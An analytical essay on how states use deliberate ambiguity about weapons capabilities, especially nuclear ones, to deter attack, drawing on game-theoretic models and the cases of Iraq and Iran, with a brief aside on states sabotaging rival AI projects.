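# Deliberate ambiguity about capabilities as a deterrent after an attack

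## How leaving a capability in doubt is meant to deter

Capability ambiguity is a policy of leaving rivals unsure what weapons or programmes a state has, or how advanced they are. It differs from doubt about how a state would respond to an attack, since a government can openly display its forces while staying vague about its intentions. The best-known cases concern weapons of mass destruction. In the late 1990s Iraq let its enemies think it might still have such weapons when it had none. Israel has never acknowledged the nuclear arsenal that almost everyone believes it has, North Korea left outsiders unsure of its capabilities for years before its first nuclear test in 2006, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Only Iraq and Iran adopted ambiguity after an attack; Israel and North Korea are contrast cases. A government with AI projects to protect could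 one day face the same choice. Under one proposed regime, states would threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, and a state whose project was sabotaged would have to decide how much of its remaining progress to reveal.

The policy is puzzling because deterrence normally depends on a rival knowing what it faces. A government deters a rival by making it expect an attack to bring more costs than gains. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2024) holds in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that a country's nuclear capabilities cannot affect potential attackers' decisions unless the attackers know of them. Yet several governments have hidden a capability, or hidden that they lacked one, in the hope of being safer. Total secrecy would not have helped them, since a rival must at least suspect a danger to be deterred by it. If concealment deters at all, it does so when the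 rival has seen enough to take the danger seriously and cannot rule it out.

### What a threat needs

A state can deter an attacker by threatening to make the attack fail, as Israel does with its Iron Dome missile defences, or by threatening to inflict pain, as Washington did in 1994 when it warned Iraq of a "horrendous price" for invading Kuwait again. Nuclear ambiguity relies mostly on the threat of pain. According to Fuhrmann, any deterrent threat works only if the defender is able to do the harm, there is some chance that it would, and the rival believes it will escape the harm if it holds back, since otherwise it has no reason to do so.

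The rival weighs the harm from punishment by how likely it is, so an unlikely threat can still deter if the harm is great enough. A government that sees a one-in-ten chance of a hidden bomb may still decline to risk losing a city. The same reasoning implies that doubt about a minor weapon will deter hardly anyone.

### Four things a state may hide

A state can hide whether a capability exists, how advanced it is, where it is, and how much of it survived an attack.

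Hiding a capability's existence deters only if others already suspect it. Israel practices a special form of ambiguity that scholars call opacity, in which others have very little doubt that the capability exists, but its owner never officially acknowledges it. NK News' *Calculated ambiguity and the DPRK's nuclear capability* quotes the historian Avner Cohen, who described a policy credible enough to deter and "opaque enough to maintain political distance, even deniability".

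How advanced a nuclear programme is depends above all on its fissile material, which is by far the hardest part of a usable bomb to get. A state also needs a device built around the material and a missile or aircraft to carry it. States make fissile material by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel or by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope U-235. Weapons grade is roughly 90%. Iran reached 60%, which Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes as "a short step" away. The step is short because most of the unwanted isotope, U-238, has already been removed by then. Natural uranium holds about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, compared with two for every three at 60% and one for every nine at 90%. According to Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran could also have used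 its 60% material directly in a crude device.

A threshold state has not built a nuclear weapon but could do so soon after deciding to. Iran was one on the eve of the June 2025 war. In *Nuclear Ambiguity at a Decision Point*, the Israeli analyst Raz Zimmt (2025) estimated that Iran needed less than two weeks to enrich its uranium stock to 90% and probably a few months to reach a first military capability. Outsiders can judge how long enrichment would take fairly well while inspectors are measuring the output. Work on the device itself (computer modelling, metallurgy, tests of conventional explosives) gives them much less to observe.

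Hiding a capability's location can strengthen a deterrent even when the rival is certain that the capability exists, because the rival cannot count on destroying what it cannot find. A state can move centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at short notice. Libya moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 for fear of attack, and on the eve of the 1991 Gulf War an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge components in his garden. Syria lacked this protection in 2007, when its programme was so undeveloped that Israeli officials felt sure the one site they bombed was all there was. Two months before the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, suggested that Iran might persuade attackers that its programme would survive an initial attack, since it could disperse and hide centrifuges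 and enriched uranium.

Inspection can narrow all of these doubts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, inspects nuclear sites and material. Its inspectors check a state's declared stocks to confirm that all the material is accounted for and none has gone to weapons work. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium. These checks give it "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of how much material there is and where. When access stops, the record breaks and the agency falls back on commercial satellite pictures. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that such pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a storage tunnel in Iran. The pictures cannot show what the vehicles carried. A government can therefore create doubt by refusing to let inspectors in, without building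 decoys or forging documents.

### Three ways to deter without a known bomb

Fuhrmann separates three mechanisms by which a state without a known bomb might deter, and states often mix them.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a nuclear bomb if others attack or challenge it. For example, the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned in March 1977 that his country would acquire nuclear weapons if it came under armed attack. The state punishes its rivals simply by having the bomb, which narrows their military options and exposes them to accidents and blackmail. Such a threat is fairly easy to believe and fairly mild. It also depends heavily on reassuring rivals that the state won't build the bomb if they hold back, because rivals who expect it to do so anyway have no reason to show restraint.

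Deterrence by delayed attack goes further, because the state would assemble a bomb after the fighting starts and then use it. No credible observer thinks Japan has nuclear weapons, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude one within a year, and China or North Korea would have to consider that before a serious clash. The delay weakens the threat because an attacker may win first, destroy the plants that would make the material, or care less about a punishment months away. An attacker can win quickly, as Germany and the Soviet Union did in 1939 when they overran Poland in little more than a month.

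The third mechanism is deterrence by doubt, which rests on the chance that a state already has a weapon it has not shown. If it does, it could retaliate at once, so delay is less of a problem. In the early 1990s the CIA put the odds that North Korea already had one or two bombs at 50-50, and Fuhrmann thinks this may have influenced some American officials when they considered military action in 1994. The example supports little more than that possibility. Fear of a hidden weapon does not always prevent an attack. In the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition against Iraq, feared that Baghdad might have a nuclear device, but the coalition still launched its ground war.

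Fuhrmann considers doubt the most likely of the three to backfire, because the state has to suggest that it may already be armed. That suggestion can invite a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have or cannot yet use. A database he compiled with Sarah Kreps contains eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. Doubt also conflicts with deterrence by proliferation, which a state protects by reassuring others that it is holding back from a bomb. The more convincing that reassurance is, the less anyone suspects that the state already has one, which weakens deterrence by doubt.

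Some scholars doubt that capabilities short of a bomb deter much. Kenneth Waltz, whom Brewer quotes, called them "at best a shaky deterrent", and Brewer's study of Iran between 2023 and 2025 found that the country became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Fuhrmann expects a programme short of a bomb to deter only where the state can produce fissile material and vital interests are at stake, and even then he expects the benefits to be modest and inconsistent.

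### Why a state might prefer doubt to disclosure

If doubt is so risky, a state needs a reason not to clear it up. The reasons depend on what there is to reveal.

A state that has nuclear weapons may want their protective effect without the penalties for owning them. In the 1970s South Korea sought only a French reprocessing plant, for civilian use, and the American ambassador in Seoul wanted it made plain that the whole security relationship was at risk. Admitting to a bomb could bring a harsher response. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that a report of existing weapons might cause the United States to act against his country. Disclosure can also set off an arms race. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared in 1961 that his country would get atomic weapons at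 any cost if Israel built them. An Israeli announcement would have put him under pressure to do so, while silence left Egypt's leaders more room to hold back.

A state that lacks a weapon may leave the matter in doubt to hide its weakness. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove all doubt in public, because he thought revealing this would encourage his enemies to attack. Doubt can also substitute for a weapons programme, and it costs less.

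The two motives support each other. If every armed state announced its weapons, silence would reveal that a state had none. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, deterrence by doubt requires some armed states to keep quiet about their weapons. Ambiguity therefore suits a government that wants weapons for protection more than one that wants them for prestige, since weapons bring little prestige when others are unsure they exist.

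The conventional view, by contrast, is that inspections promote trust and peace. Which view is right depends largely on what the rival wants. Proof that a state is unarmed will calm a rival that fears the weapon, but it will encourage one that has held off attacking only because the weapon might exist. Baliga and Sjöström use a formal model to work out when each effect is stronger.

### What an attack changes

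After a first strike, a state knows that its rival was willing to attack at least once, and this affects some means of deterrence more than others. According to Fuhrmann, serious attacks tend to harden a government's resolve to get nuclear weapons. The attacker probably knows this and may assume that the victim has already decided to build the bomb, so a threat to build it only if provoked again loses much of its force. The victim can still threaten to retaliate, now or later, but that threat depends on what capability survived the attack.

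After an attack, outsiders often don't know what capability the victim has left. UN News' *Iran-Israel crisis* (2025) reported that the day after the American raids of June 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was asking for access to assess damage he could describe only as likely "very significant". Press reports later summarised by Iran International suggested that Iran had moved most of the enriched uranium at its Fordow plant before the bombs fell, but President Trump insisted that the Iranians "didn't move anything". This kind of doubt can arise without a deliberate policy. The victim can choose whether to end it, but if it stays silent, it does not control how the rival interprets its silence. The rival may settle on a worst-case estimate, which assumes the most dangerous possibility consistent with the evidence. In Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles*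 (2026), the nuclear expert Edwin Lyman made the related point that the strikes could have left a greater security threat than would have existed if the IAEA had kept full access.

Openness also carries a new risk, because an honest account of what survived an attack is also a list of targets. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that after an attack Iran must file a special report giving the location and status of its nuclear material. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Iran has refused access to the bombed sites because it says the IAEA would pass classified information to the attackers. Information could reach them even without a disloyal inspector, since IAEA reports go to member governments and regularly reach the press. On 27 February 2026, Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) described activity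 at Isfahan, where diplomats believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was stored. New American and Israeli strikes began the next day. The timing is weak evidence that the report guided the strikes, because the diplomats had already named Isfahan and the new campaign aimed to topple the government. But it shows why a state expecting another attack might see a routine declaration as dangerous. In a June 2025 statement, the IAEA said Iran could take special measures to protect its material only in line with its safeguards obligations, which meant letting inspectors verify where the material was.

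## A model of when doubt prevents an attack and when it provokes one

Baliga and Sjöström asked whether the world would be safer if strong states could force inspections on weak ones. Their game pairs a big power that everyone knows has advanced weapons with a small power that starts without them and may try to get them. Iraq was their opening example, but the game fits any two states with this imbalance. They designed it for a first attack, and it needs some changes to fit a state that has already been attacked.

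### The players and their choices

At the start, only the big power knows how much it would gain by attacking, and only the small power knows whether its government is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy government is rational but has different aims from a normal one, and it might share its weapons with terrorists or use them in some other way that hurts the big power.

The big power can open with a message, such as a demand or a reassurance, that costs nothing and doesn't bind it. The small power then secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Once it knows the result, it chooses whether to let inspectors in. Inspectors always determine correctly whether it has weapons, and their findings become public, but they cannot tell whether its government is normal or crazy. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

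Let *a* be the big power's gain from attacking, *c* the harm it suffers if it attacks an armed small power, and *d* the harm it expects if it leaves one alone. The small power loses *L* if attacked, but being armed reduces that loss by *g*.

| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | Big power gets *a* − *c*; small power gets *g* − *L* | Big power gets *a*; small power gets −*L* |
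| Big power holds off | Big power gets −*d*; small power gets 0 if normal, more if crazy | Both get 0 |

The small power also pays for its weapons programme, if it has one, and bears a small cost when it admits inspectors.

Big powers differ in how much they would gain from attacking. For a dove, *a* is below zero, so it would not attack even an unarmed state. A hawk gains so much that it attacks whether or not the small power is armed. An opportunist attacks only an unarmed state. The small power does not know which type it faces, and only an opportunist's behaviour depends on what it believes about the small power's weapons.

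### The attack rule

Suppose the inspectors stay out and the big power puts the chance that the weapon exists at *p*. An attack brings *a* for certain and costs *c* with probability *p*, so on average it is worth *a* − *pc*. Holding off costs *d* with probability *p*, so it is worth −*pd*. The big power attacks if *a* − *pc* is greater than −*pd*, which rearranges to:

*a* > *p*(*c* − *d*)

The right-hand side is the attack threshold, the smallest gain that would make an attack worthwhile. A state trying to deter an attack wants this threshold to be high.

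Doubt enters the rule through *p*, and its effect depends on whether *c* or *d* is larger. If fighting an armed state is worse than living with one, *c* is larger, and a higher *p* raises the threshold and deters an attack. If living with an armed state is worse, the bracket is negative, and a higher *p* lowers the threshold and provokes an attack. The same policy can therefore deter one of the small power's rivals and provoke another.

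The effect can reverse quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, *p* is 0.5, *c* is 10, and *d* is 2 if an armed small power is normal and 30 if it is reckless (Baliga and Sjöström's "crazy" type). If the big power sees a 5% chance that an armed small power is reckless, *d* averages 3.4 and the threshold is 0.5 × (10 − 3.4), or 3.3. At 25%, the average rises to 9 and the threshold falls to 0.5. At 30%, the average is 10.4 and the threshold is −0.2, so even some doves would attack. The reversal comes at about 29%, where the average *d* equals *c*.

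Above that point, more doubt makes an attack more likely. Suppose a big power would lose slightly by attacking an unarmed state, with *a* at −0.1. If it sees a 30% chance of recklessness and a 20% chance that the weapon exists, the threshold is −0.08 and the power doesn't attack. If the chance that the weapon exists rises to 50%, the threshold drops to −0.2 and the power attacks. Baliga and Sjöström's results don't cover this region because their assumptions keep the threshold above zero, but it follows from their payoffs.

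A rival that assumes the weapon exists raises its estimate of *p*, which protects the small power as long as *c* is larger than *d*. But a rival that assumes the worst about the weapon will probably assume the worst about its owner too, which raises *d*. If the estimate of *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and the estimated chance of recklessness from 5% to 30%, the threshold would fall from 3.3 to −0.36.

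Baliga and Sjöström also assume that an attack removes the whole threat. They mention that it might remove only part, and set the possibility aside as a complication that would add no new insight. For a programme spread over hidden sites, it matters a good deal. Let *r* be the share of the threat that a strike removes, a term that is not in their paper. An attacker then still faces the remaining harm, (1 − *r*)*d*, if the weapon exists, and the rule becomes:

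*a* > *p*(*c* − *rd*)

Their version is the case where *r* is 1. If a strike would remove only 30% of the threat, the threshold at a 25% chance of recklessness rises from 0.5 back to 3.65.

| Chance that an armed owner is reckless | Average *d* | Threshold if a strike removes all of the threat | Threshold if it removes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.49 |
| 25% | 9 | 0.5 | 3.65 |
| 30% | 10.4 | −0.2 | 3.44 |

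With *r* at 0.3, the threshold stays above zero even if the rival is certain that the owner is reckless. So even a government that its rival considers reckless can deter an attack by keeping its capabilities in doubt, if the rival does not expect a strike to achieve much.

### Full disclosure

The attack rule treats *p* as fixed, but the small power decides whether to arm, and its decision depends on what its rival will be able to see. Baliga and Sjöström therefore look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. They find three important ones.

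Under full disclosure, the small power admits inspectors whenever it has weapons, so a refusal shows that it has none. With the 5% figures, an unarmed state faces attack from every big power whose *a* is above zero. An armed one faces attack only if *a* is above 6.6, the threshold when *p* is 1. Visible weapons therefore prevent some attacks as well as helping in a war. Unless the weapons programme is very expensive, the small power always tries to arm, whether its government is normal or crazy, even though the inspectors do their job perfectly.

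### Full ambiguity

Under full ambiguity, the small power refuses inspectors whether it is armed or not. Because the rival cannot tell whether a secret weapon exists, the weapon does not prevent an attack by itself and is useful only in a war. Suppose a weapons programme costs 3, succeeds half the time and, if it succeeds, saves the state 10 in a war. Its expected benefit is then 5 times the chance of an attack, so a normal government will start the programme only if it thinks that chance is above 60%. A crazy government also values the weapons for other reasons and always tries to get them.

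Normal governments cannot all stay unarmed, however. If they did, any hidden weapon would belong to a crazy government, the threshold would fall below zero, and the danger of attack would give normal governments a reason to arm. In equilibrium, a normal government arms some of the time, or always if arming is cheap enough. Baliga and Sjöström argue that the government need not leave this decision to chance. Uncertainty about the programme's cost is enough to create the doubt, because outsiders who do not know the cost cannot tell whether the government has found the programme worthwhile.

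A hidden weapon becomes more alarming when normal governments arm less often. Suppose 5% of governments are crazy and always try to arm, while normal ones try only a fifth of the time. Crazy governments then make up about 21% of the owners. Ambiguity discourages normal governments from arming, so it raises the rival's estimate of *d* for any state it thinks has armed.

### Why an armed state keeps quiet

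Opportunists leave armed states alone, so an armed state might seem to have every reason to show its weapons. If the rival still thought after an inspection that an armed state had a 5% chance of being reckless, the inspection would raise the threshold from 3.3 to 6.6. Every armed state would then want to be inspected, and the rival would no longer doubt which states were armed.

Under full ambiguity, nobody expects a state to reveal anything, so a sudden disclosure makes the rival reconsider what kind of government it faces. Both normal and crazy governments would like to avoid an attack, but a crazy one gains more from being left in peace with its weapons, so it has more reason to disclose them. The rival therefore concludes that the owner is crazy, and the threshold falls to 10 − 30, or −20. A normal government stays quiet for fear of sending that signal.

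The argument depends on how a rival would interpret something that never happens in equilibrium, which is a weak basis for predicting what real governments will do. Baliga and Sjöström show that the inference passes a standard test of reasonableness, and they add another reason for silence that does not depend on it. Some big powers might not want to attack an unarmed state but might attack one they knew to be armed, even if their view of its government stayed the same. An armed state would hide its weapons from these "tough doves". The same game also has the full-disclosure equilibrium, in which revealing a weapon carries no stigma because every armed state does it. Either silence or disclosure can sustain itself, and the model does not determine which one states will adopt.

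### Mistakes, and who gains from doubt

Ambiguity can provoke an attack as well as prevent one. In the 5% example, a big power in doubt attacks if its *a* is above 3.3. If the small power is armed, ambiguity exposes it to strongly tempted rivals, with *a* between 3.3 and 6.6, that would have held off had they seen the weapon. If it is unarmed, ambiguity protects it from weakly tempted rivals, with *a* between 0 and 3.3, that would have attacked had they known there was no weapon. Whether the small power benefits overall depends on how many rivals of each sort there are, and Baliga and Sjöström could not settle that in general.

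Whether the big power benefits from ambiguity depends mostly on how much it costs the small power to arm. If a programme is so expensive that a normal government would not arm even under inspection, the conventional view is right and the big power gains nothing by tolerating doubt. At somewhat lower costs, ambiguity prevents enough arming to make doves, hawks and opportunists all better off. When arming is cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists prefer inspections so that they know when to attack. Hawks and doves never prefer inspections, because the findings would not change what they do.

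In Joel Sobel's 1992 model, as Baliga and Sjöström summarise it, states cannot change how strong they are. Doubt protects weak states, and strong states dislike it because it stops them from taking advantage of weakness. Baliga and Sjöström instead let the weak state choose whether to arm, and a strong state may then do better by letting it stay ambiguous about its weapons. For some parameter values, the two sides' interests are even reversed, with ambiguity helping the big power by reducing arming and hurting the small power through mistaken attacks.

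### Mixed inspections

In the remaining equilibrium, opportunists in the middle of the range, who have the most use for information, open with a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections. The small power responds by trying to arm and showing any weapons it gets. Doves, hawks and the opportunists closest to them open with a conciliatory message. The small power then keeps inspectors out, and if its government is normal, it arms only some of the time.

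A hawk sends the friendly message because it means to attack anyway and would prefer an unarmed target. The small power knows this, so the message reassures it only if hawks are not too common. With the programme costs used above, they must make up less than 60% of hawks and doves combined. Baliga and Sjöström thought hawks would be rare where the weapons are nuclear, since few governments would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to pass weapons to terrorists.

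### What the rival wants to destroy

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the opportunist attacks when it learns that there is no weapon. Many real attackers instead want to destroy a weapon or a programme, and would regret striking if they found nothing there. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models this kind of attacker, which resembles the tough dove that Baliga and Sjöström mentioned in passing. A state facing such an attacker is safe if it proves that it is unarmed, and in danger if it leaves doubt.

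In the model, a weak state chooses whether to build a bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Doing so harms the government, for example by lowering its standing at home, and some governments would rather be attacked than accept that harm. The strong state does not know which kind of government it faces. Its intelligence service reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with a known probability.

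In the worked example, the strong state sometimes attacks a weak state that has no bomb, even when its intelligence service correctly reports "no bomb". The intelligence is right 80% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the weak state is the kind that never opens. The other kind opens and is safe, so the strong state can infer from a refusal that it faces the kind that never opens, which builds a bomb 82% of the time. A report of "no bomb" lowers the estimated chance of a bomb only from 82% to about 53%. At 53%, the example's payoffs make attacking and holding off equally attractive. The strong state attacks 37.5% of the time after such a report, because if it never did, the weak state would always build.

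In this model, the strong state is more aggressive when its intelligence is less accurate, partly because it knows that its rival is then more tempted to build a bomb. If its intelligence is accurate enough, the strong state never attacks after a "no bomb" report. Better intelligence leaves both sides at least as well off, and Jelnov and colleagues point out that the weak state might even gain by leaking information to its enemy. A leak could partly replace an inspection without humiliating the weak state.

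*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) describes the same danger for military investments large enough to shift the balance of power quickly. If rivals can see such an investment perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war stops the state from making it. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Refusing inspections looks much worse here than in Baliga and Sjöström's game, because concealment removes the visibility that restrained both sides.

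*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) compares a world with inspections and one without. It also lets the strong state pay the weak one to disarm. The weak state is either "motivated", meaning it wants nuclear weapons for their own sake, or normal, meaning it wants them only if it expects an attack. The strong state feels threatened only by a motivated state that has nuclear weapons, and it does not want to attack a state it knows is unarmed.

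Doubt can still deter an attack in this setting, but for a different reason. If inspectors reveal that a state has armed, the strong state takes this as a sign that its government is motivated and becomes readier to attack. Normal states then sometimes arm for protection. Without inspections, the strong state can't draw this conclusion, and it is more cautious because it might be attacking a harmless government. Benson and Wen found that doubt deters an attack and suits everyone only if the strong state is moderately worried and the motivated government values weapons for use in war but values simply having them even more. They suggest that India before its 1998 nuclear test may fit. The United States hoped India would not test, but it worried less about an Indian bomb than about a North Korean one.

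The possible combinations of worry and motivation in the model fall into six regions, and ambiguity makes war less likely in only one. Deterrence by doubt therefore needs special conditions, but the number of regions doesn't show how rare those conditions are in practice, since real disputes need not be spread evenly across the six. Inspections also make payments more likely in the model, because a strong state is more willing to pay for disarmament it can verify.

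*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) presents an earlier version of their model, in which fear alone can lead a government to build nuclear weapons. A government with little interest in nuclear arms builds them if it expects an attack, and its rival attacks because it expects the government to be armed and dangerous, so both expectations prove correct. A state that has just been bombed has reason to expect another attack, which makes it a likely candidate for this outcome.

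These models differ on what doubt does mainly because some assume an attacker looking for weakness and others assume one that fears a weapon. A state may also face both kinds at once. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) models this case. One adversary is inclined to attack if the state is weak and the other if it is becoming strong, so any public answer might provoke one of them. In this model, ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

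### Doubt about how far a programme has got

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, the small power gets one attempt at a weapon. Real programmes take years, and a rival often knows that one exists without knowing how close it is to finishing. Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) models this doubt. Its states bargain over a series of periods, and in each period the state without the new weapon has some chance of getting it. That chance usually grows with time. The rival wants to postpone war for as long as it safely can, so it watches the programme and waits until success seems close.

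If the rival can see everything, it knows when the programme has reached its last step, and it has the strongest possible reason to attack then. If it can see nothing, it can't identify that moment and has to rely on rough odds. Suppose it knows only that the programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. It may judge each year that a war is not yet worth fighting, but the programme has a 41% chance of succeeding within five years. Concealment thus delays an attack, and the programme may succeed in the meantime. Bas and Coe think something like this happened in the late 1940s, when the United States did not attack the Soviet programme partly because it expected a Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

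A rival would ignore a state's announcement that its progress is slow, because the state would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections, however, can prove it. A state whose programme really is slow may have to admit inspectors once enough time has passed for the rival to fear that the programme is close to completion, while a state that is nearly finished should stay silent. Over time, a refusal to admit inspectors may therefore start to look like evidence of rapid progress, especially if the state has admitted them before.

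Bas and Coe's later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), lets the rival observe both effort and progress, but imperfectly. Surprise bombs, crises over suspected progress and mistaken preventive wars can then arise by chance, depending on when the programme advances and when the rival finds out. They report that the progress of real programmes and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most encounters between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek the bomb, so transparency does not always reduce the danger.

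Uncertainty about the future can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states can foresee shifts in power and assumes instead that they estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. Some wars still occur in its model, but fewer than standard models predict. A rival that is unsure whether a programme will ever change the balance of power has less reason to fight over it now.

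### What changes after a first attack

None of these models covers successive attacks on the same state, and several quantities they hold fixed would change between attacks. The harm *c* is what a state can still do to an attacker after being struck. If a first strike cut *c* from 10 to 6 in the earlier example and *p* stayed at 0.5, the threshold would fall from 3.3 to 1.3 at a 5% chance of recklessness. At a 25% chance it would fall from 0.5 to −1.5, and doubt that had given a little protection before the attack would now provoke another.

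The share of the threat that a new strike could remove, *r*, may move the other way, because a state can lower it by scattering what is left and hiding where it is. With *c* at 6, a 25% chance of recklessness and *r* at 0.3, the threshold recovers to 1.65. Secrecy about location is therefore more dependable than secrecy about whether a weapon exists, because a lower *r* raises the threshold whatever the rival thinks of the government. But Bas and Coe note that a limited strike costs less than a full war but may have to be repeated, and a rival that gives up on bombing may decide that only an invasion or a change of government would work.

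A first attack also changes what each side believes. The small power can rule out having faced an ordinary dove, so a conciliatory message from the same rival will reassure it less. The rival may read a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of recklessness, or as fear of being bombed again. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors report only whether weapons exist, but real inspectors also learn where potential targets are. The risk that this information leaks to the attacker raises *r* in the rule.

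## Iraq: doubt about weapons it no longer had, 1991–2003

After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, Saddam Hussein gave the nuclear programme more resources and hid it. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of his meetings, he told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. He wanted total secrecy at that stage and nearly achieved it, as Israeli intelligence first heard of the hidden enrichment work only in 1989. American-led bombing wrecked much of the programme during the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then found that it had been far larger than Washington knew, which left analysts who had underestimated Iraq wary of doing so again.

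### From secret destruction to invasion

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, under international supervision. Sanctions would stay until it did. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid its nuclear and biological programmes. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the arms industry, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." Saddam expected sanctions to last three years at most. When the inspections proved more thorough than expected, he ordered Kamil in July 1991 to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no proper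 record of what it destroyed and got rid of many older records that could have confirmed the destruction.

*Regime Strategic Intent* (CIA, 2004) is the fullest account of these decisions. It is a chapter of the report that Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group wrote after searching occupied Iraq for weapons. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, told the group that the secret destruction had done Iraq as much harm as the decision to invade Kuwait. Iraq had largely disarmed, but by destroying the weapons secretly it had lost the means of proving it.

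Officials tried to hide what the programmes had been. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges, they stripped the laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica without detectable traces of enriched uranium. Others loaded nuclear documents into a railway carriage and shuttled it between Baghdad and western Iraq.

In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. Kamil fled to Jordan the next month, and the government, unsure how much he would reveal, withdrew the denial. Security officers trucked boxes of hidden documents to his chicken farm and steered the inspectors there, so that he would take the blame. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long undisturbed. The documents were genuine, and the CIA later concluded that major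 concealment had ended that year. UNSCOM instead concluded from the episode that Iraq's leaders had organised a successful deception, and it began to investigate the security services that had carried it out.

The inspectors left in December 1998 after months of disputes over access. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, and Saddam kept inspectors out for almost four years.

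Inspectors returned in November 2002, under an American threat of war and a new Security Council resolution. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpile before the UN withdrew them on 18 March 2003. The invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Saddam had held stocks of weapons of mass destruction in 2003, though it did not rule out that a few weapons of no military significance remained.

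### The evidence that Saddam was bluffing Iran

After the invasion, many people explained Saddam's behaviour as deterrence by doubt. On this account, he had disarmed to get sanctions lifted but wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980–88, that missile strikes on Tehran had helped force a ceasefire, and that his arsenal had discouraged the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. The CIA judged that Iraq had almost no militarily significant stocks by the mid-1990s, but that Saddam's "perceived requirement to bluff" made it too dangerous to reveal this clearly, especially to Iran. He thought the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate. He compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

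In captivity, Saddam gave a similar explanation to George Piro, an Arabic-speaking FBI agent. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) introduces the records of their conversations, which ran from February to June 2004. In his notes of 11 June, quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Piro described the threat from Iran as "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. Saddam worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States would do. He thought the inspectors would have shown the Iranians "where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq", as quoted by the Mail & Guardian.

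These remarks support a narrower claim than people usually draw from them. Saddam was explaining why he kept inspectors out after 1998, and his explanation doesn't cover the false declarations of 1991. Much of it is also about hiding targets and weak points, which a ruler can want to do without hoping that anyone will believe he has secret weapons. But Piro also noted that Saddam believed Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, so Saddam may also have wanted them to believe he had such weapons.

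Saddam's statements to the FBI also call for some caution because he was a prisoner facing trial, and fear of Iran was a motive his American captors could readily understand. He acknowledged to the FBI that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. That destruction was the main source of the doubt, so it would be odd for him to call it a mistake if he had created the doubt on purpose, though he may have changed his mind after losing the war.

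Saddam's lieutenants gave mixed testimony. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a cousin who had directed chemical attacks on the Kurds, said that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak and concealed that he was deceiving the world, but never discussed deception as a policy. Humam Abd al-Khaliq, a former minister, recalled that Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing, and attributed Saddam's silence to ego.

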